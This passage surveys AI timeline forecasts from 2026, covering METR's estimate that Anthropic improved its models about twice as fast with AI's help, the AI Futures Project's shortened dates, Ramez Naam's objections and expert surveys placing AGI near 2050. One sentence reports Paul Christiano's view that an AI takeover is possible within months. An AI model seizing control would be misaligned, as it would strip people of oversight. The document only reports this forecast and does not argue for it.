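By August the group doubted the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They added two measures, revenue and coding uplift. They favour coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means no help, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling and 3 after two.

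A report from METR on 5 November changed their dates much more. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration.

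The finding matters for anyone still reasoning from GPT-3, because a spending trend can't predict how long the acceleration will last if training compute didn't cause it. But the evidence is difficult to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping competitors go faster. The estimate also depends on the choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gives 1.4.

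Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's own median had been about 2030. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly a system that a company would rather have on its own than the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

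Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration. That median deserves less weight than its precision suggests, because even the most aggressive version of the model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance by November. The remaining runs are therefore unlikely outcomes of a model that may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues say they haven't yet worked out why the model missed the acceleration.

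Others also shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2021 had argued for gradual progress with years of warning, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. According to Inc. Russia, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%.

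### The objection from ordinary work

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from tasks that AI companies give their own models. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026. Google's models reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's did so on tasks of about 16 minutes after Naam adjusted the figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates derived from the Epoch index are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

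Part of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and someone who knows the particular code can be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of three- or fourfold, which is at most two doublings, or about eight months at the pace the AI Futures Project assumes. Naam's better argument is that the length of task models could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the gap will widen, and no fixed correction will close it. Four or five months is a short period for judging a trend, though the AI Futures Project also relies on a recent change of pace.

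Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This finding weakens METR's guess about the share due to AI, but it doesn't contradict METR's statement about training compute, because a company can also add staff and run more experiments.

### A gap of more than twenty years

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions). The median expert forecast AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the survey's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

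| Forecast | Made in | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the Institute defines it | Median 2047 |
| Experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the Institute defines it | Median 2050 |

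Different definitions can't explain most of this gap. Automating all white-collar work is at least as demanding as the Institute's standard, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds by the end of 2027. The Institute's panel answered before Astra and METR's report, and some members would probably give earlier dates now, but not two decades earlier.

Forecasters who expected faster progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. But *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress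 on its quantitative predictions had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%.

These scores mostly cover benchmarks and other near-term measures, and someone can predict those well while being decades wrong about when AI will replace most office workers. The short forecasts can at least be tested soon. If no AI company has a system it prefers to its human researchers by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the date. The median expert's forecast can be proved wrong that soon only if AGI arrives early.
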